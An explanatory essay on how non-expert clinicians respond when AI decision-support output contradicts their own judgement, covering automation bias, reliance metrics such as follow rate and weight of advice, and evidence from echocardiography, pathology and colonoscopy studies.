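# Do Non-Expert Clinicians Judge Machine Advice on Its Merits or Defer to It?

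## Machine advice in the hands of junior clinicians

Clinical decision support systems are computer programs that help doctors and other health workers make decisions about patients. Some apply rules written by people, for instance to warn when two drugs interact. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from many worked examples. Hospitals use these systems to read scans and heart tracings, take measurements and check prescriptions. In most of these uses, a clinician sees the output and remains responsible for the decision. Sometimes the output contradicts the clinician's own conclusion. It is still unclear how clinicians with little training in a task settle such conflicts, which matters in practice because they stand to gain most from the programs.

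Take a trainee who is learning echocardiography, the examination of the heart by ultrasound. The trainee stops the moving picture at the point where the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, is at its widest, marks the inner surface of the wall on each side, and gets a diameter of 54 millimetres. A program then places its own two marks on the same picture and displays 48. Only one figure can go into the report. The 54 is the trainee's initial judgement, and the figure that goes into the report is the final judgement. A case like this, in which the machine's output differs from the initial judgement, is a disagreement case. (Two measurements hardly ever agree to the last fraction of a millimetre, so anyone who studies such cases has to decide beforehand how big a gap counts.)

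### What the programs produce, and where it comes from

The program in the example has a real counterpart. *Automated Left Ventricular Dimension Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence* (Howard, Stowell and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that finds four points on an ultrasound image of the heart and uses them to calculate the width of the left ventricle and the thickness of its walls. *Automatic segmentation of 15 critical anatomical labels and measurements of cardiac axis* (2024) describes a program that traces the outlines of structures in the fetal heart. The program in *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026) diagnoses the type of cleft on a prenatal scan and draws boxes around the key structures. Prescribing systems display a line of text that recommends a drug. Some tools now help earlier, during the scan itself.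 *Real-time deep learning-based image guiding and automated left ventricular measurements* (Pettersen, Sabo and colleagues, 2025) tested one that guides the operator so that the ventricle does not appear foreshortened, and combined it with automatic measurement.

Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that older instruments such as laboratory analysers supply a value for the doctor to interpret, whereas decision support supplies an interpretation. The 48 millimetres looks like a laboratory value, but it depends on a judgement about where the wall ends and the cavity begins, and the trainee judged that differently.

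The network learned from labels, which were marks that cardiologists and echocardiographers had placed by hand. Howard and colleagues collected 2,056 pictures, and one of nine experts labelled each. For every point, the network produced a map of the picture that was brightest where it located the point. Training software adjusted the network's internal numbers to bring this map closer to the expert's mark, and went through the whole collection 300 times. The target for each point was a blurred spot several pixels wide, because an expert who marks the same picture twice does not hit the same pixel.

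The people who supply such labels, for training or testing, are the annotation pool. A single person labelled each training picture for this network, which a trainee who hears that 17 hospitals collaborated on it may not realise. Opinions were explicitly pooled only in the test, where 13 experts each marked 200 new pictures twice without seeing one another's marks, and the median of their answers served as the correct one. Against that standard, the program's median error for the ventricle at its widest was 1.1 millimetres. The individual experts' median errors ranged from 1.1 to 2.8 millimetres, so the program did as well as the best of them.

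### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert clinician is one with little training in the task at hand, whether a trainee new to ultrasound or a consultant of twenty years' standing who never learned to measure a ventricle. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) asked 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine to diagnose chest X-rays with advice on the screen. The comparison separated task expertise from seniority, because the internists and emergency doctors had slightly more years in the profession (10.8 on average against 9.5) but little formal training in reading images. The radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were about twice as high. Doctors without radiological training often have to read X-rays at night and at weekends without a radiologist's report.

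Many studies measure skill more crudely, by years of experience or rank. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) counts pathologists with less than five years' experience as junior. The readers in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) range from postgraduate trainees to chief physicians. These measures are a fair stand-in for skill within one specialty, but not when senior doctors from other specialties do the work. They also give little idea of how inexperienced some users are. In *AI-Augmented Point of Care Ultrasound in Intensive Care Unit Patients* (2025), novices scanned the hearts of intensive care patients after two hours of training.

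### Choosing well, or copying a better reader

Junior clinicians usually do better with a good program than without one, and they often gain more than their seniors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI assistance raised junior pathologists' accuracy by 12.5 percentage points and senior pathologists' by 4.4. The breast pathology study found the same pattern for biopsies. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to diseased and healthy samples, rose from 0.826 to 0.956 among juniors and from 0.942 to 0.994 among seniors. With the cleft program, three junior radiologists missed 3.9% of clefts, about the same share as senior radiologists (4.1%).

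Trainees could achieve gains like these either by checking the program's advice or by deferring to it. Howard and colleagues found that their network made its largest errors on poor pictures and had particular trouble telling the inner surface of the back wall from the mitral valve apparatus. A trainee who knows this can check the program's lower mark. If it sits on the valve, the chamber will come out too narrow, which would explain why the program measured 48 and the trainee 54. If it sits on the wall, the trainee should probably give up the 54. Marks further along the ventricle than the trainee's own are not a concern, because experts differ in that direction too and the diameter comes out much the same. Another trainee may enter 48 without looking because the program is usually right, and a third may do so only when feeling unsure. As long as the program is usually right, all three will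 improve on average.

The whole gain in measurement can even come from the machine. In *Empowering Medical Students* (Dadon and colleagues, 2023), students used handheld ultrasound to estimate how much of its blood the ventricle pumps out with each beat. Their agreement with expert echocardiographers was only 0.29 on kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while "students + AI" reached 0.64. But the second figure came from the program's own measurements of clips the students had recorded, which no student had weighed against an estimate of their own. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Point-of-Care Ultrasound*, a review from June 2026, still presents the result as a benefit of AI assistance for novices, which is fair as far as the scanning goes but doesn't consider their judgement.

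The laryngeal study recorded readers' answers before and after they used a model. Of 800 assessments, 99 changed from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong, a net gain of seven percentage points. Nearly all the corrections came when the model was right, and most of the new errors came when it was wrong. When the less experienced readers disagreed with the model, they ended up with its answer 44.8% of the time, so as a group they were not simply copying it. This percentage doesn't show why they switched.

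Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4, now an old model, in which doctors with access to it scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so if doctors had generally copied its answers, their scores should have risen much more. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (2026), which deals with stress ultrasound of the heart, describes clinicians' reliance on the machine when they disagree with it as less well understood than their reactions when they agree.

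### What hangs on the answer

Howard and colleagues envisaged staff confirming or editing the points their program proposed. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the clinician in this role the "final filter", and cautions that the arrangement depends on reviewers being effective and consistent, which people sometimes are not. A trainee who enters whatever appears on the screen signs the report without independently checking the program's points.

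How often clinicians correct machine advice does not show whether they catch its errors. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (2023), cardiologists reviewed initial assessments made by either a program or a sonographer, and they made substantial changes to the program's less often. The program's assessments may have been better, or the cardiologists may have been lax in reviewing them. Their final readings also agreed more closely with earlier clinical readings when the program had made the initial assessment, which supports the first explanation. A trainee has no such record of sound earlier readings to compare with new ones.

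The difference between judging advice and deferring to it matters to patients when the machine is wrong. The intensive care program was highly accurate when it reported a weak heart, but it missed many weak hearts, so a normal result called for caution. A novice who accepts every normal result will miss the same patients the program missed. AI assistance can also introduce new errors even when it improves accuracy overall. In the breast study, pathologists reading frozen sections (samples examined during an operation) got 11.6% of reads wrong on their own. With AI, they corrected most of these errors (8.7% of all reads), but got wrong another 2.1% that they had first read correctly.

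Machine advice may also affect what trainees learn. Nguyen, in *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026), uses "never-skilling" for a competence that fails to develop because a machine always goes first, and argues that oversight by people who have not built up their own reasoning is fragile. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with kidney specialists and obstetricians, raises a similar concern that an easy-to-use system may lead juniors to treat its output as a verified conclusion instead of testing it. Both are arguments about what could happen. The nearest measurement in Sánchez's review is a before-and-after study of colonoscopy, in which doctors' unassisted detection of adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after routine use of AI. That study concerns the loss of a skill already acquired,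 and its design cannot rule out other causes.

### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the clinic

Aviation researchers encountered automation bias well before it became a medical problem. It is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. In *Automation bias* (1998), a study of airline-type cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described automated cues serving "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a simple rule of judgement, such as "the computer is usually right", that uses a few cues and ignores other available information. The bias leads to two sorts of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, they follow a wrong prompt without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as the trainee would by entering 48 when the program's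 mark is plainly on the valve.

Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots more careful by holding them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked more and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there, which is a reason to be cautious about people's own accounts of how they decided.

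The clearest numbers come from a laboratory task that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the same research programme. Eighty undergraduates steered a simulated aircraft while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that prompted them, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were. Overall, the aided students did better, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to flag, while the unaided students missed 0.18 of them. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong prompts. Blind faith explains these errors poorly, because the students underrated the aid, putting its accuracy at about 82% when it was 94%. Steering took up attention throughout, and some students may not have looked at the gauges. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010),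 in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, give attention a central role for this reason, and they conclude that the bias affects novices and experts alike.

The move into medicine owes much to *Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) that selected 74 studies from some 13,800 papers. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard's (2012) doctoral thesis, contains the full review and pools four experiments with erroneous computer output. Three involved heart tracings, and one involved nurses checking drug orders. With the computer output, 54% of decisions were wrong, compared with 42% in the control groups, and the pooled estimate was a 26% increase in risk. In four other studies, clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11% of cases. Inexperienced users tended to gain most from decision support and also to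 be more easily misled, though some studies found experienced users making the same errors.

Goddard then ran an experiment in which 26 general practitioners each wrote prescriptions for 20 invented patients, before and after receiving advice that was wrong 30% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. Doctors with less clinical experience changed their answers more often but did not make more harmful switches from right to wrong. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because harmful switches were few, as Goddard acknowledges, and the less experienced doctors may have started with fewer right answers to lose.

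## Judging an output, deferring to it, and what behaviour can show

In Goddard's experiment, a general practitioner who reconsidered the patient's other drugs would have left the same record as one who simply trusted the screen. To tell them apart, we need a definition of deference that does not depend on whether the final answer was right, and some idea of what each measure can detect.

### Three ways of adopting an output

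Suppose the trainee who measured the ventricle at 54 millimetres gives way and enters the program's figure of 48, which is correct. Now suppose that, on the same image, the program had put its lower mark on the mitral valve apparatus and displayed 43. If the trainee were just as unsure and the program's output looked just as confident, would the trainee still have adopted its figure?

Under blanket deference, the trainee would still accept the 43, and would accept the program's number on every other picture too. Under confidence-weighted following, the trainee would also accept it, because they switched out of uncertainty (or because the program seemed sure), and neither has changed. The same trainee would have kept the 54 on a picture that left no doubt. Under content evaluation, the trainee would compare the mark with the wall, see that it is in the wrong place, and reject the 43.

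The imagined case has to keep the program's displayed confidence the same, because a well-designed program tends to display lower confidence when it is wrong. Otherwise, a trainee who followed only confident outputs would reject the 43 without looking at the picture, and would seem to have checked it. If the trainee keeps the 54, we also need to ask whether they would have kept it had the program been right, because some people never change an answer and so reject every wrong output without checking any.

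*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) applies the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's "pre-emption thesis" to AI. According to this thesis, a trusted authority's word replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence rather than adding to it. A trainee who always defers treats the 48 this way on every picture, while one who defers only when unsure does so on some. The thesis does not imply that such trust is a fault, and Lack and colleagues give patients' trust in their doctors as a legitimate case.

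To judge an output on its content, a person needs something to check. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use the example of a program that states that a path leads from a maze's entrance to its exit. A person can confirm this only by solving the maze, but if the program draws the path, they can just trace the line. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 experimental comparisons of AI explanations. The explanations clearly helped people and program together to beat either alone in only five, and in all five the explanation allowed this kind of check. Most of the others described how the program had arrived at its answer, for instance by highlighting influential words. The ventricle program lies somewhere in between, because it shows its marks on the picture. If it gave only the number 48, the trainee would have to measure again to check it.

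### Hard cases

A trainee spends an afternoon copying a program's figures into reports, and every figure is right. This is still blanket deference, because the trainee would have copied a wrong figure just as readily.

Another trainee looks at the program's marks on forty pictures, finds each of them on the wall, and accepts all forty. This is content evaluation, although the follow rate is 100% and the record is identical to the copier's. The two records will differ only when the program makes a mistake that the second trainee can see. A good program may take weeks to make one, so experimenters insert errors deliberately.

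A third clinician accepts about seven outputs in ten and rejects the rest on a whim, perhaps to feel less dependent on the machine. Some of the rejected outputs will be wrong, and the clinician will appear to have caught those errors. But the clinician would have accepted each of the accepted outputs even if it had been wrong, so there was no evaluation. This isn't blanket deference either, since the clinician rejects some outputs. The three definitions do not cover everything people do.

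Asking what a clinician would have done "had the output been wrong" also requires specifying how wrong. The imagined error has to be plausible at a glance and visible on inspection, because even a habitual copier would reject a ventricle measurement of 480 millimetres, and even a careful cardiologist would accept 47 instead of 48. A trainee who studies every mark but cannot tell the valve apparatus from the wall would still have accepted the misplaced mark, just as a copier would, but would have caught a mark in the middle of the chamber. It seems fairest to call this content evaluation that fails for one kind of error. Missing one seeded error is therefore weak evidence of deference, and weakest for non-experts, because checking a measurement takes mostly the same knowledge as making one.

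Finally, the trainee might split the difference and enter 51. If they always move halfway, they would have moved halfway towards the 43 as well, so the compromise involved no more checking than copying does, even though it looks judicious.

### Rules of thumb as errors and as tools

Blanket deference and confidence-weighted following are both heuristics, and psychologists disagree about what that implies. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people judge probabilities and quantities by a few rules of thumb, which usually serve them well but sometimes lead to severe and systematic errors. In one experiment, volunteers watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who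 had seen it stop at 65. Researchers in this tradition compare judgements with a standard from logic or statistics and look for the rule of thumb that explains the difference. Research on automation bias mostly follows the same pattern.

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues studied where simple rules succeed. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), he and Daniel Goldstein compared simple rules with statistical methods at guessing which of two German cities was larger. One rule checked the cues in order of usefulness, stopped at the first that separated the two cities, and ignored the rest. It did as well as multiple regression, which weighs every cue. Simple rules need little data and avoid overfitting, which means mistaking chance features of a sample for a pattern. Berger, Analytis and colleagues claim the same advantage in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) for their own rule, in which a second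 person breaks the tie whenever the first person and the machine disagree. Gigerenzer judges a rule by how well it suits a particular environment and doesn't consider simplicity a defect.

The two schools could agree on every fact about a trainee's performance and still assess it differently. One would point to the pictures on which the trainee gave up a correct 54 for a wrong 48. The other would consider all the pictures and ask whether a person with that skill and that much time could have done better. Fok and Weld make a similar distinction between outcome-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the output turned out to be right, and strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if following the output was the best policy given what the person could know. Whether a clinician ought to defer is a separate question, but the distinction also affects measurement, because nearly all the usual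 measures grade by outcome.

### Counting what happens in disagreements

The follow rate is the simplest measure. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define it as a conditional probability:

follow rate = Pr(final judgement = output, given that output ≠ initial judgement)

The follow rate excludes cases where the clinician and the machine already agree. If the trainee and the program both say 48, a final answer of 48 doesn't show how much either influenced it. The follow rate alone also doesn't show how well clinicians judge the advice, so researchers calculate it separately for cases where the machine is right and cases where it is wrong. Discrimination means following the machine more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

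Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of ratios that do nearly the same job:

relative AI reliance = switches to a right output ÷ cases with a wrong initial judgement and a right output

relative self-reliance = right initial judgements kept ÷ cases with a right initial judgement and a wrong output

When a task has only two possible answers and the clinician and the machine disagree, one of them must be right. Relative AI reliance is then the follow rate when the machine is right, and relative self-reliance is 100% minus the follow rate when it is wrong. With more than two possible answers, the measures can differ from these rates because both the clinician and the machine may be wrong. For example, a doctor may suspect pneumonia and the program may suggest heart failure when the patient has a clot in the lung. That case counts towards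 neither measure. Later experiments have used both measures, including *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which deals with data in which some answers are much more common than others. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports them alongside the overall follow rate, which it calls the "switch fraction", and accuracy in disagreement cases alone.

Keeping the two ratios separate is better than merging them into one score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants became no better at telling good advice from bad. When the advice was wrong, they overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

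"Appropriate reliance" has no settled meaning. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured it and found three competing views of what it is. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so most of the evidence on these measures comes from people without expertise in the task. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if people are more accurate with advice than either they or the machine would be alone. Guo and colleagues object to the more common definition, that people should follow right outputs and reject wrong ones. A team that does worse than the machine alone has presumably followed it too little, yet most of its losses may count as over-reliance under this definition because they came from accepting wrong outputs. The definition also treats a close call and a reckless decision as the same mistake.

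All of these ratios require an initial judgement, but in ordinary practice the output is often on the screen from the start. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) work with this situation in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, and note that people who are asked for an answer first may become attached to it. Without an initial answer, one can count only adherence, the share of final answers that match the machine's, which includes those that would have matched anyway. Adherence and accuracy constrain each other only loosely. Suppose a machine is right on seven of ten two-option cases, and the final answers match it on seven. If those are the seven it got right, accuracy is 100%. If they include all three of its errors, accuracy is 40%. Conversely, if final accuracy is 70%, adherence could be as low as 40% or as high as 100%.

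### Sensitivity and criterion

Two people can have different follow rates because one is better at spotting errors, or because one is more willing to take advice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two. Berger and colleagues treat a right output as the signal. Adopting a right output is a hit, and adopting a wrong one is a false alarm. Then:

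sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of zero means the person adopts right and wrong outputs equally often, as the clinician who rejects outputs on a whim does. A negative c means they lean towards accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it. For a strict copier, d′ is undefined, because both adoption rates are 100% and z of 100% is infinite.

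Final accuracy in a two-option task follows from the two rates and from how often the person (H) and the machine (M) are right. If their errors are independent, and if people never abandon an answer that the machine shares:

accuracy = H × M + H × (1 − M) × (1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − H) × M × hit rate

Berger and colleagues applied this model to ten datasets with 1,229 people and more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks ranging from skin cancer and colonoscopy to fake hotel reviews. People and machine disagreed on about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted the machine's output only 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means that people discriminated slightly between right and wrong outputs and had a strong tendency to keep their own answers.

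People's inclination to accept or reject advice can reduce their accuracy more than their inability to tell good advice from bad. In the hotel-review task, people were right 51% of the time and the machine 87%, so accepting more advice would have greatly improved their results even if they had become no better at recognising a bad output. People who performed better unaided did not use advice in a systematically different way from those who performed worse. The averages call for some caution because, in four of the ten datasets, different people worked with and without the machine, and Berger and colleagues had to infer the follow rates from the difference between the groups.

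### Measurements and partial moves

The trainee with the ventricle can do more than switch or stay. For such cases researchers use the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the machine's answer that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) ÷ (output − initial judgement)

A trainee who starts at 54 mm, sees an output of 48 and enters 48 has a weight of 1. Entering 51 gives 0.5, and keeping 54 gives 0. Entering 55 gives a negative weight because the trainee has moved away from the output. If the output had been 53.8, entering 53.5 would have given a weight of 2.5, so researchers usually drop cases with tiny disagreements or cap the weight.

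Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, used the measure in a study that resembles the trainee's situation. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound pictures of the head, first alone and then, at least a day later, with a model's estimate. They normally work out the age from measurements and had not been trained to do it by eye, so they were non-experts at this task. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7. The model's error was 9.4 days.

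The average weight of advice was 0.65, which could mean that people always moved about two-thirds of the way to the model's estimate, or equally that they copied it on two-thirds of the pictures and ignored it on the rest. The clinicians differed widely. After seeing the model's estimates, one gave an answer within its range on only 29% of pictures, while two did so on every picture. One of these two came close to declaring blanket deference, remarking that if the algorithm had proved accurate, "this is as much explanation as I need to use it confidently".

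Continuous measurements also raise the problem of what counts as a right output. Nicolson and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by comparing the model's estimate with the clinician's initial judgement. The clinician should move towards the estimate only if it is closer to the truth, and any movement towards it counts as reliance. By this standard the clinicians behaved appropriately on 65.8% of pictures. It is hard to say whether that is good, because a clinician who copied every estimate would score the percentage of pictures on which the model was closer. The model had less than half the clinicians' error, so that percentage may well have been higher than 65.8%.

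An average can also hide how often people don't change their answer at all. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers advice on four tasks, such as dating a painting or spotting sarcasm. Everyone got the same advice, but half were told it came from an AI and half that it came from people. Participants answered on a sliding scale before and after seeing the advice. They changed their answer in 34 to 54.5% of cases, depending on the task and the label. The label affected how often they changed their answer, but had no detectable effect on the size of the changes they made.

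Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore split the process into two stages. In the activation stage a person decides whether to use the advice at all, and in the integration stage how much to move. They fitted a regression to each, with allowances for differences between people and between items:

log-odds of changing the answer = constant + b₁ × own confidence + b₂ × confidence of the advice + b₃ × agreement with the advice + b₄ × prior belief in the source + further terms

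size of the change = the same sum, with coefficients of its own

In the activation stage, people who were more confident by one standard deviation had about 44% lower odds of changing their answer (b₁ = −0.584). More confident advice raised the odds by about 24%. A stronger belief that this kind of adviser was good at the task raised them by about 28%, but had almost no effect on how far people moved their answers. A smaller experiment with 37 dermatologists, who decided whether to biopsy skin lesions, gave similar coefficients for the two kinds of confidence, and the more experienced dermatologists were less likely to change their answers.

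Someone who already agreed with the advice and became surer of it also counts as activated, so activation is not quite the same as following the advice. Even so, both cues that define confidence-weighted following mattered: people's own confidence and the confidence of the advice. The model has no term for whether the advice was right or whether anyone had checked it, and people who checked the advice only when unsure would produce the same kind of coefficients.

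### An example with two answers

A hypothetical clinician reads 2,000 scans, each of which either shows the disease or does not. The clinician feels sure about half of them and is right on 90% of those. The clinician feels unsure about the other half and is right on 50%, so overall accuracy is 70%. A machine reads the same scans and is right on 85% of each half, regardless of whether the clinician is right.

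The clinician and the machine disagree on 720 of the 2,000 scans. The machine is right on 510 of these and the clinician on 210. Both are right on another 1,190 scans, and both are wrong on the remaining 90. A clinician who always picked the right answer when the two disagreed would still get those 90 wrong, for an accuracy of 95.5%, compared with 85% for one who always copied the machine.

Now suppose the clinician follows the machine whenever they feel unsure and never when they feel sure. They get 900 answers right in the sure half and 850 in the unsure half, or 87.5% overall, which is more accurate than the machine. Among the disagreements, they adopt 425 of the 510 right outputs (83%) and 75 of the 210 wrong ones (36%). Their d′ is about 1.33, three times the value calculated from the averages in Berger and colleagues' data, even though they never compared an output with a scan.

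This clinician's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice comes from self-knowledge. With only two possible answers, the machine is right in a disagreement exactly when the clinician is wrong, so anyone with a sense of when they are likely to be wrong also has a sense of when the machine is likely to be right. The table compares this clinician with others who settle the same 720 disagreements differently.

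| How the clinician settles disagreements | Follow rate, machine right | Follow rate, machine wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps own answer | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Always copies | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Rejects three outputs in ten at random | 70% | 70% | 80.5% |
| Follows only when unsure | 83% | 36% | 87.5% |
| Checks; catches half the wrong outputs, rejects a tenth of the right ones | 90% | 50% | 87.7% |
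| Checks; catches half the wrong outputs, rejects three-tenths of the right ones | 70% | 50% | 82.6% |
| Chooses perfectly | 100% | 0% | 95.5% |

The clinician who checks and rejects a tenth of the right outputs has nearly the same accuracy as the one who checks nothing and follows only when unsure, and a slightly lower d′ (1.28). A clinician who checked every output and rejected 17% of the right ones and 64% of the wrong ones would have the same follow rates as the one who checks nothing. So discriminating between right and wrong outputs does not prove that a clinician evaluated their content. Sorting the disagreements by confidence could separate these last two clinicians, because the one who checks nothing adopts every output in the unsure half, right or wrong.

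Beating the machine doesn't prove that a clinician is judging its outputs, either. The clinician who follows the machine only when unsure scores 87.5%, compared with 70% alone and 85% for the machine, and so meets Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance. Whether someone meets that standard also depends on which cases the experimenter selects. Schemmer and colleagues tested 200 people on hotel reviews with a program that was 86% accurate, but chose the reviews so that half the advice was wrong. Someone who always copied the advice would have scored 50% on those reviews. This selection provides plenty of wrong outputs to observe, but makes the machine much easier to beat than it would be in use.

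Following when unsure worked in the example because the machine was as good on the hard scans as on the easy ones. Suppose instead that it is right on 95% of the scans where the clinician feels sure and on 75% of the others. Its overall accuracy is still 85%, but a clinician who keeps to the same rule now gets 82.5%, less than the 85% they would get by copying the machine. Their follow rates become 80% for right outputs and 74% for wrong ones, so the discrimination almost disappears although their behaviour hasn't changed. Gigerenzer insisted on this dependence on environment. Comparing follow rates between studies is also risky for this reason if their machines fail on different kinds of case.

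Guo and colleagues measure how far a clinician falls short of the best achievable score, and why. Their baseline is the better of the clinician alone and the machine alone, which is 85% in the original example. Their upper benchmark is the score of an ideally rational person who sees the same evidence. If every scan contains enough evidence to choose correctly between the clinician's answer and the machine's, that score is 95.5%, which leaves 10.5 percentage points to gain. The clinician who follows the machine only when unsure gains 2.5 of them. This clinician adopts 500 outputs where the ideal person would adopt 510, and loses only half a point by following too rarely. Guo and colleagues call the other 7.5 points discrimination loss, because the clinician adopted about the right number of outputs but some of them on the wrong scans.

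If the clinician can get nothing more from the scans, the only evidence left is how sure they feel, and a rational person with that evidence alone would do exactly what this clinician does. The benchmark then falls to 87.5% and the loss to zero. A trainee may be in that position, and an outsider who sees only the answers cannot tell whether the trainee could have read more from the scan.

People who look for errors also find some that are not there. A clinician who catches half of the machine's wrong outputs gets 105 more of the 2,000 scans right than a copier does, but loses one for each right output they reject. If they reject more than 105 of the 510 right outputs, or about 21%, they do worse than the copier. To beat the clinician who follows only when unsure, they must reject fewer than about 11%. Beginners who have just learned to look for misplaced marks could easily exceed both limits,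 and a department that ranked clinicians by accuracy would then place the copier above them.

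## Comparing one's own reliability with the machine's

In the example with two answers, following the machine only when unsure worked because the clinician was wrong more often when unsure. To choose this way, clinicians have to estimate how likely they are to be right and how likely the machine is to be right. Beginners might be bad at both estimates, because they may not know which features they have overlooked and they have seen few of the machine's mistakes.

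### Twenty-one endoscopists and 504 lesions

The most detailed evidence on both estimates comes from colonoscopy. When doctors find a growth in the bowel, they try to tell by eye whether it is an adenoma. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) gave this task to 21 endoscopists from five countries. Ten were experts with at least five years of colonoscopy experience, and 11 were non-experts who had each performed fewer than 500 colonoscopies.

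Every endoscopist watched the same 504 short videos twice. Each video showed one lesion. In the first session, a program drew a green box around the lesion but offered no diagnosis. The endoscopists diagnosed the lesion and rated their confidence on four levels, from very low to very high. At least two weeks later, they watched the video again with the program's diagnosis on the screen. This could change from frame to frame between "adenoma", "non-adenoma" and no prediction, and it appeared without a confidence score. The endoscopists then diagnosed the lesion again and reported what they took the program's overall diagnosis to be and how confident it had seemed. The correct diagnosis came from laboratory examination of the tissue.

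Reverberi and colleagues summarised the results in four odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 75% gives odds of 3. Each ratio divides the odds in the second session by the odds in the first:

influence = odds of giving the program's diagnosis, with advice ÷ without

accuracy = odds of a correct diagnosis, with advice ÷ without

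effectiveness = the accuracy ratio for lesions the program got right

safety = the accuracy ratio for lesions the program got wrong

A safety ratio of 1 would mean that wrong advice did no harm, and lower values mean more harm.

| Odds ratio | Experts | Non-experts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 2.88 | 3.20 | 3.05 |
| Accuracy | 1.15 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| Effectiveness | 3.22 | 3.65 | 3.48 |
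| Safety | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

If a non-expert has an even chance of diagnosing a lesion correctly, these ratios imply that a correct output from the program raises that chance to about 78% and a wrong one lowers it to about 39%. For an expert starting from the same even chance, the figures are 76% and 31%. The non-experts therefore gained slightly more from correct outputs and were hurt less by wrong ones. With the program's help, they performed about as well as the experts did without it.

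Reverberi and colleagues think the experts were more vulnerable to wrong advice because they were being careful. On this account, experts accepted more false "adenoma" outputs because they would rather remove a harmless growth than leave a dangerous one. This fits their finding that advice made the experts better at recognising adenomas but no better at ruling them out. If this explanation is right, the safety ratio partly measures how much each group feared missing an adenoma.

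### How confidence entered the decision

Both expert and non-expert endoscopists were more accurate when they were more confident. The program was also more accurate when they thought it was more confident. The table shows both relationships alongside the follow rates in the 1,524 disagreement cases that Reverberi and colleagues analysed.

| Confidence level | Initial diagnosis correct, by own confidence | Program correct, by its perceived confidence | Follow rate, by own confidence | Follow rate, by program's perceived confidence |
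|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 64% | 67% | 70% | 28% |
| Low | 69% | 72% | 74% | 44% |
| High | 81% | 86% | 67% | 83% |
| Very high | 85% | 91% | 60% | 89% |

Endoscopists' confidence in their own diagnoses predicted their accuracy, but only modestly. Even diagnoses made with very low confidence were right almost two times in three, whereas the clinician in the example was right only half the time when unsure. When endoscopists disagreed with the program, they followed it 60 to 74% of the time at every level of their own confidence, but the rate rose from 28% to 89% as the program appeared more confident to them. Their own confidence was nearly as good a guide to their accuracy as the program's apparent confidence was to its accuracy, so they probably gave their own doubts too little weight.

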